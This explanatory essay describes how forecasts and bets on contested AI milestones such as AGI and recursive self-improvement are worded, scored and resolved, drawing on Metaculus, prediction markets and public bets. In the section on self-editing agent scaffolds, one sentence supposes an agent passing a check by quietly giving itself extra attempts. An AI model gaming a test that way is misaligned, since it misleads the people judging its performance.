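# How forecasts of contested AI milestones are resolved, and what happens when one judge decides afterwards

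## How a forecasting question is settled

People answer a forecasting question about a future event with probabilities, such as "70 per cent likely". Once the outcome is known, somebody rules on how the question came out, and this ruling is called the question's resolution. It determines which forecasters score well and, where they have staked money, who gets paid. Most resolutions cause no trouble because the outcome is clear, as when a candidate wins an election or a share price closes above a given level. Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) can be harder to resolve. Forecasters have for years predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for AGI. Whoever resolves such a forecast has to decide what the words meant as well as what happened.

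Forecasters accept formal rules because nobody can prove a loose prediction wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that a forecaster whose prediction fails can always say the event nearly happened or will still happen. A tournament with fixed questions and a published score removes those excuses. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started one in 2011 and put more than 200 questions to five competing research programmes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Even that wording doesn't settle whether a patrol boat running down a fishing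 boat by accident would count as a violent incident.

### From draft to ruling

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) would call "Will it rain an inch in Paris on 1 May?" a proto-question, because its general meaning is clear but nobody could settle it objectively as written. Drafting turns it into a question that an outsider can check. FutureSearch, the company behind the paper, built an AI system to do the drafting, and the system's checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication left only 1,499 of its 14,073 refined questions.

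The usual check on a draft question is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a person who knows every future fact, but has no judgement of their own, could answer it without first asking what it means. The decision analyst Ronald Howard called this the clarity test, and in *Decision Analysis* (1988) he credited it with defining the subject of a discussion, whatever claims people then make about it.

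The rain question does not quite pass. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether the author means Paris in France or Paris in Texas, and in which year. A storm can soak one district and miss the next, so the choice of rain gauge matters. So does the definition of a day, since weather services often count from one morning reading to the next. No reasonable person would fight over the answers to these points, and one sentence can include them all, so that the clairvoyant can answer at once: "Will Météo-France's daily figures show at least 25.4 mm of precipitation at the Paris-Montsouris station for 1 May 2027?"

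That sentence contains the resolution criteria and the resolution source, which every finished question needs. The resolution criteria are the written conditions under which the question resolves YES, NO or to a particular date. The resolution source is the publication, dataset, person or body used to determine the answer, here the French weather service. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores users' probabilities for accuracy, also advise adding fallback criteria in case the source stops publishing. Question writers should also decide whether they are asking what the source reports or what actually happened. If the gauge jams and Météo-France publishes a zero on a day of floods, a question about the published figure resolves NO, while a question about the rain resolves YES. Metaculus' *Question checklist* makes what actually happened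 the default, unless the question's writer has stressed otherwise.

The question opens after moderators have reviewed the draft. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text, because people have already made forecasts based on the old wording. Forecasters can revise their probabilities as news comes in, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasting stops at the close date, which for the rain question should be just before 1 May begins, so that nobody can forecast once it is already raining. The listed resolution date is only an estimate of when the answer will be available and is not binding.

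The arbiter, which may be one person, a panel, a vote or a computer program, then applies the criteria and issues a ruling. The event date is the day the event happened, and the ruling date is the day the arbiter rules that it did. If Météo-France posts its figure on 2 May and the arbiter acts on 3 May, the event date is still 1 May. For rain, this gap of a day or two hardly matters. If a question asks *when* something will happen, Metaculus scores forecasters on the date the criteria were satisfied, even if conclusive evidence turns up later. A ruling that an event happened on some earlier date is a retroactive determination.

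Sometimes the arbiter cannot answer a question fairly and annuls it, so that nobody wins or loses on it. Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for this. A question is "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because a gauge broke and no other record survives. It is "Annulled" when the facts are clear but don't fit the question, often because an unstated assumption turned out to be false. Metaculus scores neither kind. The site compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and argues that cancelling is fair because, if two careful people read the same text in two reasonable ways, a YES or NO would punish one of them through no fault of their own.

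Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8 per cent of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, compared with about 4 per cent of their own machine-written questions. The second figure rests on three annulments in a sample of 100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so the apparent advantage over human-written questions is uncertain. All three questions were annulled because data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted collection in one case, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required figure.

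### What a ruling does to the scores

The IARPA tournament used the Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues define as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. The original 1950 version adds the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question but doesn't change the ranking. Suppose Anna gives the inch of rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.2.

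| Forecaster | Forecast | Score after a YES ruling | Score after a NO ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On the day, 30 mm falls. The correct ruling is YES, and Anna beats Ben easily. But suppose the arbiter reads the wrong row of the table and rules NO. This is a false NO, a ruling that the event did not happen when it did, and it gives Ben a much better score than Anna. A false YES is the opposite mistake. No one can detect the error from the formula, because its "outcome" is whatever the arbiter declared.

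One question proves little about either forecaster, since unlikely things happen. As Bosse and colleagues note, only a long run of questions can distinguish a good forecast of 70 per cent from a poor one of 60 per cent. Over such a run, the arbiter's careless mistakes will partly cancel out, but a consistent bias will remain. An arbiter who is always slow to recognise a certain kind of event will keep rewarding the people who doubted it.

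There is a subtler effect. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes Brier scoring as a way to get people to report their true probabilities, and a line of algebra shows why it works. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the best report is *q* = *p*. But *p* is the probability of a YES *ruling*. A forecaster might think an event has an even chance of happening, and expect the arbiter to miss it 40 per cent of the time if it does happen and never to rule YES if it does not. That forecaster's best report is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. A reader who takes this as the forecaster's estimate of the chance of the event itself will be badly misled, even though the forecaster has done what the scoring rule rewards.

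### Who rules, and what is at stake

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. For questions it considers especially important, the site may appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority over that one ruling. Administrators can also resolve a question again if they later find that the first ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. Forecasters mainly risk their record, although some tournaments pay prizes. The site scores each person against a neutral baseline and against other forecasters.

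Manifold is a prediction market where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and read the price as a probability. They trade in mana, a play currency that can't be converted to cash. Each YES share is worth 1 mana if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. The question's creator normally decides the outcome and may use their own judgement, so creators can even ask whether they will enjoy a party. Manifold's moderators correct blatant errors but leave a ruling alone if the creator can defend it, even poorly. If a market is annulled (resolved "N/A"), traders get their stakes back but lose any profit they made by selling early, which can push their balance below zero.

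Users disagree about which of these two styles is better. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* concedes that the average Manifold question is far too vague, but says it is not uncommon for Metaculus rulings to depart from the fairly clear answer because of a technicality. The participant adds that requiring such precision would stop many people from asking questions at all. Tight criteria protect forecasters from the arbiter's whims, but they can also force the arbiter to give an answer that few people would consider right.

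Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, let people bet real money on forecasting questions. A winning share typically pays one dollar and a losing share nothing, so a wrong ruling pays the wrong traders. Kalshi settles its own contracts under published rules. Polymarket relies on an oracle, the mechanism that reports the real-world outcome to the market, and a dispute there can end in a vote among holders of a crypto token.

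Expert panels suit questions that no dataset can answer. Tetlock describes a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT for forecasters to predict expert opinion as well as measurable events. For example, they would predict whether a panel of Russia specialists will believe, at the end of 2016, that Russia has become more aggressive over the year. The panel's consensus would determine the correct answer. Tetlock compares this to a beauty contest in which people predict other people's opinions. In his own tournament, forecasters staked their reputations because the organisers could not pay them for accuracy.

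In a private bet, the two parties set the stake and, if prudent, name an arbiter in advance. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly" required or what counted as a restaurant. They ended up with an arbiter, who had to clarify the terms as well as apply them, five years after they made the bet.

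### Why AI milestones are harder

The clairvoyant can see every test result, every company's internal records and every payroll in the world, but would still have to ask what "Will AGI exist by 2030?" means. Some ambiguities are as easy to fix as the ones about Paris, such as whether "by 2030" includes the year 2030 and whether a system counts if it exists only inside a laboratory. It is harder to settle whether the AI must match an average adult or a leading specialist, whether it must do so on all intellectual tasks or on most, and who draws up the list of tasks. People who have thought hard about AGI give different answers because they hold different concepts of it, and no wording will be neutral between them. Metaculus lists a related question, whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, among those that do not easily pass the test.

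The standard remedy is operationalisation, which replaces a vague concept with conditions that someone can check. Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that one can settle with complete clarity tend to be about small things, while policymakers care about large ones. He suggests asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. Margaret Levi, who was in his audience, objected that several separate signs of Chinese aggressiveness might not add up to an aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that they need not; they only shift the odds. Shifted odds are useful to someone weighing a policy, but an arbiter who must rule YES or NO on the large question still has no rule for adding up the small ones.

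Even people who share a definition may disagree about the date. AI systems improve model by model and unevenly across tasks, so one may translate at a professional level long before it can run a research project. There may be no particular day on which a system clearly crosses the threshold. When a date is merely vague, Metaculus by convention takes the midpoint of the period, so an event known only to have happened in January resolves to about 15 January. This works only if people agree on when the period starts and ends. If a transition takes three years and the deadline falls in the middle of it, the choice of date determines how the question resolves.

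Météo-France publishes its weather readings whatever they show, but much of the evidence about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of producing better AI, which then does that work better still, is in developers' own records of code, experiments and staff time. Metaculus warns that a question can fail if it assumes an organisation will provide information and the organisation doesn't. It also warns that a question is biased towards NO when showing that the event occurred takes a lot of research. A false NO is therefore more likely if a developer stays silent, and a developer too eager to announce success can cause a false YES. Metaculus ordinarily rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with an exception for important ones. It is hard to see how anyone could establish from public sources, in that time, whether a company's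 AI had begun to improve itself.

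## How platforms turn "AGI" into a testable event

Most existing questions and bets define AGI in one of four ways: by a list of tests, a company's announcement, a list of human tasks that judges assess, or an economic statistic. With any of the four, a question may resolve YES when few people would say AGI exists, or NO when most would say it does.

### A list of tests

Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two Metaculus questions. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Metaculus put "weakly general" in the title later. The other question asks about the first "general" AI system and has harder tests.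 Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an earlier version of that question's criteria, and Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves the Metaculus text from February 2026.

| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Claimed for GPT-4.5; the contest no longer runs |
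| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Claimed for GPT-3 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Claimed for GPT-4; training data unchecked |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No qualifying attempt known |
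| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted test known |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No demonstration known |
| General | Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer set covering many subjects | Probably met |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | No qualifying result known |

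The claims in the first three rows come from Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 post in which he counted three of the four conditions as met, with only the video game outstanding. An arbiter could not simply accept his count, because he credited three different models, while the question requires one system to meet all four conditions. He also credited GPT-3 with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but the condition requires a more robust version of it.

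The SAT condition is harder to judge because it excludes any system trained on ten or more SAT exams. Developers train their models on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish a full list of it, so an outsider can't check the condition. A strict arbiter might disqualify every modern model. A current model would very probably reach the required scores, but somebody would still have to run all three tests on it and decide how to treat the training data.

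The Turing-test condition has a different problem, because it relies on a contest that no longer runs. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner's annual contest offered a silver medal to a program that could fool its judges in text, but it stopped running around 2020 without ever awarding one. Metaculus had a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. Only five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and the question resolved "Ambiguous", presumably because a contest that has ended cannot award anything. An arbiter who read the question literally could have answered "never", which would have rewarded whoever was most doubtful about AI, even though the end of a contest is no evidence about what AI can do.

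The "weakly general" question can still be resolved because its criteria mention a test "of the type that would win" the medal, so nobody has to win the medal itself. Metaculus' administrators must decide what that type is, and they have had to infer it from transcripts of old contests. A related question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, whose median forecast was 60 per cent. In December 2024 it was closed but not yet resolved.

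The remaining condition is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from the 1980s. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. Others worried more about the game. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule as reasons for betting NO. Laboratories have little to gain from testing their best models on such an old game under these limits, so a forecast about general intelligence now depends partly on whether anyone runs the test.

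Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI can already pass all four tests, and that for each test there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will ever run it properly. If these chances are independent, the chance that somebody runs all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66 per cent. A forecaster who was certain of the AI's abilities would still have to allow a one-in-three chance that the demonstration never comes. With ten tests the figure falls to 35 per cent. Independence is only a convenient assumption, of course. One enthusiast might run the whole set, or everybody might lose interest in all of it at once. Depending on how the gaps coincide, the true figure for four tests lies somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent. If any three tests out of four were enough, it would rise to about 95 per cent under independence, at the price of admitting a system that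 cannot do the fourth thing at all.

The question on the first "general" system is less exposed to this, because a demonstration is only one way to resolve it. The developers can also make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria, or a small committee can vote. The conditions have also become easier. The earlier version on Manifold requires at least 75 per cent in every subject of the question-and-answer set, as well as an average of 90 per cent. By February 2026, Metaculus' text no longer included the 75 per cent minimum. A model that is very weak in one subject could therefore pass under the newer text, and anyone who forecast on the old text and never came back now has a forecast on an easier question.

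Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models, which found AI closest to meeting the language and reasoning conditions and well behind on robotics and coding. AI coding has improved so much since then that meeting the APPS condition may now take little more than someone running an old benchmark. Progress on the robotics condition is harder to judge. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI milestones, records late-2026 demonstrations in which a robot hand ties a bow on a gift box and pipettes liquid. Both tasks require dexterity, but neither involves following a manual through hundreds of small steps.

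A system might pass everything on this harder list and still not be AGI. The analysis on Longterm Wiki warns that such a system might not act independently enough to replace human workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry about a rigid model that cannot develop new capabilities for itself. That market stood at 76 per cent for "too weak", though with only seven traders. The list could also exclude a system that many people would call AGI. An AI that could do every office job would fail it for years if nobody gave it a robot body to assemble a model car.

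In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. A year earlier, the page for Anthony's question had shown 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The median for the weakly general system moved only six weeks earlier despite a year of rapid progress, perhaps because the main obstacle is now a test that nobody has run. That median has moved much further before, from October 2042 in about 2022 to January 2026 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

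The middle half of the forecasts for the weakly general system began on 23 September 2026, a month before that snapshot. Read literally, forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that the milestone had already been reached and only lacked a ruling. Some of that probability may come from people who have not updated their forecasts, and it is unclear how many of the roughly 1,800 forecasters have read the conditions. The medians may also have shifted since then. TheZvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people shortened their timelines in November after a report by the evaluation group METR.

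### An announcement

A contract can avoid tests altogether by paying out when a company says it has AGI. Kalshi's contract, which appears in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, resolves YES "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029. OpenAI is the only source used to settle it ("Outcome verified from OpenAI"). In April 2026, traders put the chance of an announcement by the deadline at 44 per cent, and the chance of one before 2027 at 15 per cent.

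Polymarket's contract, as reproduced by the market-data site Struct, has a wider trigger. It pays out if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI by 31 December 2026. The main source for resolving it is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. In June 2026, YES shares traded at around 12 or 13 cents. A contract with the same wording covered the previous year, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows its YES shares ending at a tenth of a cent.

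The wording got its first serious trial on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the greeting with which the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing. He said several other things around the same time, and they do not all point the same way:

- Looking back in a couple of years at when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", in the version that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives.
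- "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.
- Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relates.
- In a later post he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, but left readers to decide whether Astra, its predecessor or its successor marked the start, as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports.

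A trader holding YES shares on Polymarket could reasonably argue that a company's president is an official representative, that companies use press briefings to announce things, and that the AGI era can hardly begin before somebody has created AGI. The argument for NO is that Brockman gave a personal opinion and avoided making it official when he had the chance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. NO seems the better reading, but YES would also be reasonable.

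Neither contract seems to have paid out. Four days after the briefing, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still mentioned the odds on what OpenAI would "announce before 2027", which suggests that Polymarket's contract remained open. There is no sign of a YES ruling since.

The two platforms could also have resolved their markets differently. Kalshi's text doesn't mention an "official representative", so a remark that satisfies Polymarket might not count there as an announcement by OpenAI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* points out that Polymarket names several sources without saying which prevails if they conflict. The platforms disagreed in this way about the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Both had markets on who would perform. Steptoe's *It's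 Not on the House* recounts how Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. More than $47 million had been traded on Kalshi's market alone.

A rule that counts any company's claim to have reached AGI can still be hard to apply. Metaculus has asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and late that October forecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance. The next year would have been harder to judge. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports the chipmaker's head's verdict on Astra a few days after its launch. Huang had already told a podcast in April that he thought AGI had been achieved, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*. He does not speak for OpenAI, so his words could not trigger either OpenAI contract. Under a rule about "any company", the arbiter would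 have to decide whether a chipmaker counts, and whether a company can announce AGI on behalf of a customer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained to Business Today that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the declaration an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

An announcement contract forecasts a decision by a company's executives, who have their own reasons for claiming AGI or not. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Tech Trenches describes how an amended deal removed that condition 129 days before Brockman's welcome. With no payment depending on the word, OpenAI has less reason to use it carefully, and a marketing claim could resolve a contract YES without AGI having been built. OpenAI might also build AGI and avoid saying so, leading to a false NO,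 because it fears regulators or because its chief executive dislikes the term. Days before the launch, Sam Altman called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. If another laboratory reaches AGI first, the OpenAI contracts still resolve NO.

Still, this form has an advantage over the list of tests, because public statements are easy to find and a narrow enough question about them is usually simple to settle. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and resolved the question NO. That result is almost no evidence about GPT-5's abilities, because the question covered only what OpenAI would claim.

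### A list of tasks for judges

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed a bet on ten tasks, which fall into three levels. Marcus is a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
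| Ordinary adult | 1. Follow a new film, summarise it accurately and answer questions about its characters and plot. 2. Do the same for new novels. 3. Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without invented facts. 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. |
| Expert | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert. |
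| The most proficient humans | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction. 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays. 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that can be verified. |

AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human help. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. For those odds to be fair to him, Brundage would need to think he had about a 91 per cent chance of winning. Marcus and Brundage asked readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. Both have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result mostly decides who picks the charities.

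A panel of judges will decide, with "broad discretion", and can take months if they want. Their instructions address the problem of untested conditions in Metaculus' lists. A task counts, even if nobody tried it, if it was technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. If *Montezuma's Revenge* were on this list, a laboratory's lack of interest in it would not matter. But the judges would have to decide what a system could have done in a test that never took place, and two informed judges could easily disagree about that.

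The eight-out-of-ten rule is also more forgiving than a rule that requires all ten. If AI could do all ten tasks, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being properly tested, the chance of at least eight tests would be 93 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for all ten. But the threshold is higher than it looks, because only six tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so Brundage also needs two of the last four. He would lose the bet if AI could do the work of most lawyers and programmers and formalise proofs, but could not write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a major discovery. One commenter on the bet said that tasks 7 to 9 would show substantially more than AGI, so the bet could resolve NO even if AI met many people's definitions of AGI.

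A YES would not prove much about many kinds of ordinary work, either. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that require physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. None of the ten tasks involves doing a job for months, with colleagues and changing instructions. Marcus and Brundage wrote that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying AGI had arrived.

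The text has already needed revision. A clarification makes *New York Times* obituaries the standard for length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that rest on material already in formal libraries, or within a few pages of it, and success now requires 20 out of 20 papers. They have not yet announced the number of extra pages. "Pulitzer-calibre" can't be clarified in a similar way, because the people who award Pulitzers can't say in advance what the next winner will be like.

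### A measured quantity

The fourth kind of criterion does not mention AI. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill used the social network X to negotiate a bet. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which is a fair bet for someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent.

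Their "single year" needed some care. If *G* is real GDP per person in a given quarter, then quarter *Q* qualifies when

*G*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *G* in any quarter up to *Q* − 4

GDP per person is compared with its previous peak rather than simply with the same quarter a year before. Suppose it peaks at 100, falls to 88 in a deep recession, and recovers to 102 a year later. It has grown by almost 16 per cent in a year but is only 2 per cent above the old peak, so MacAskill's side does not win.

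Under other clauses of the bet, only human beings count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and if a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. If the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter, whom the parties have not yet chosen, will decide. The question about the Loebner medal seems to have lacked such a provision.

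This is by far the least ambiguous of the four criteria, and the furthest from AGI. "AI-driven" is in the bet's title but not in its resolution criterion, so MacAskill's side would win even if a major advance in energy production or an accounting change pushed the figure above the threshold. A false NO is much more likely. AGI could arrive in 2032 and spend its first two years in pilot projects, or regulators could hold it back. Even very fast growth might fall short. If US output per person grew by 12 per cent a year for five years, it would rise by 76 per cent in total, and Moll's side would still win. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.41 per cent a year. That forecast comes from only 35 people and measures something different, but it suggests that people who take AGI as given do not necessarily expect 15 per cent.

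People who don't want to wait until 2033 could watch interest rates. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that explosive growth, if it were coming, should show up in real interest rates. The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay more. Rates are available every day, but they reflect investors' expectations about AI, which can be wrong.

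### Precision against relevance

The growth bet is an extreme case of the trade-off between rigour and relevance that Tetlock described. Its parties made the ruling almost mechanical by giving up on the question of whether AGI exists. Marcus and Brundage stayed closer to what people mean by general intelligence, so they need a panel with wide powers. Metaculus tries to get both rigour and relevance with its lists of tests, but the older list has not worked very well. In 2020, its tests were supposed to indicate AGI. By Mollick's count, models that few people would call AGI had passed three of them by early 2026, and the fourth had become an obstacle for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

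That history is the best argument for loose wording. A precise criterion locks in its author's guess about which abilities go together, and the guess goes out of date. A judge given only the word "AGI" can take account of what people have learned since. Prize designers have made a similar case. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* summarises five principles from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, including that judges should apply the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. He also wanted a winner to meet an absolute standard, not just beat the other entrants, and he found that the Loebner Prize did not satisfy all five principles.

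Forecasters of AGI do not agree on what would count as achieving it, whereas the sponsor of a prize wants a particular achievement and can recognise it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that forecasters would argue over the details of even a shared definition. When a question is loosely worded, a forecast therefore combines a guess about how fast AI will improve with a guess about how the judge will settle those arguments, and nobody but the forecaster can separate the two.

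The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it graded its previous ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, under the rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The last of its nine new predictions in October 2026 reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee contrasts this with an expert panel that wrote its definition down first, comparing AI with the top tenth of experts in non-physical work and capping its cost at five times a human's. That panel's median date is 2050. Because the report's prediction doesn't define AGI, readers cannot tell how much of the 23-year gap reflects different expectations about AI and how much reflects different meanings of "AGI". Benaich will have to choose a definition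 when he grades the prediction in the autumn of 2027, and by then he will know which definitions make him right.

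## How a self-improving AI can be defined

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is an even looser term than AGI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use it inconsistently, and that its broadest sense, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, could cover almost any technology. Smiths, for example, have long used hammers to make better hammers. The term has caught on anyway. In September 2026 OpenAI and its chief scientist each published a piece about it, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

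People who forecast self-improving AI may mean at least five different things. The easiest to achieve is a program that rewrites its own prompts, and such programs already exist. The hardest is a feedback loop that keeps speeding up AI progress without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI has not reached that point.

### A program that edits its own scaffold

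A language model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that contains its prompts and tools and controls what it does next. An AI agent can improve its performance by rewriting this scaffold, without any change to the model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and uses their scores on two programming benchmarks to decide which to keep. AIDE2, by a team at Weco, tries changes to the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps those that score better.

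Self-improvement of this sort is fairly easy to check. With the same model and computing budget, the edited program should beat the original on a test that the agent did not use to choose its edits. Without the budget condition, an agent could pass by giving itself ten attempts at each problem instead of one.

The word "itself" is ambiguous. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its agents, but parts of the search process that selects them never change. If a program can't alter its model or its selection procedure, an arbiter could fairly rule that it has improved only part of itself.

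### AI that writes most of a laboratory's code

One criterion could be that AI wrote more than half of the lines merged into a company's codebase in a given month. Anthropic has published this kind of figure in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The Next Web headlined its report on the essay *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Both figures are well above half, but a question with a threshold of 85 per cent could resolve either way, depending on which one the arbiter used.

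"Writes" is also ambiguous when a programmer describes a function in detail, accepts the AI's version and then rewrites a third of it. Even if AI writes a large share of the code, it may not account for a large share of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark's figure that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web reports that human code review had by then become the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

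Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed to get a research result, and AI makes that part eight times faster. The time needed falls to

0.60 + 0.40 / 8 = 0.65

of what it was, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be only 1.7 times.

### AI that leads research under supervision

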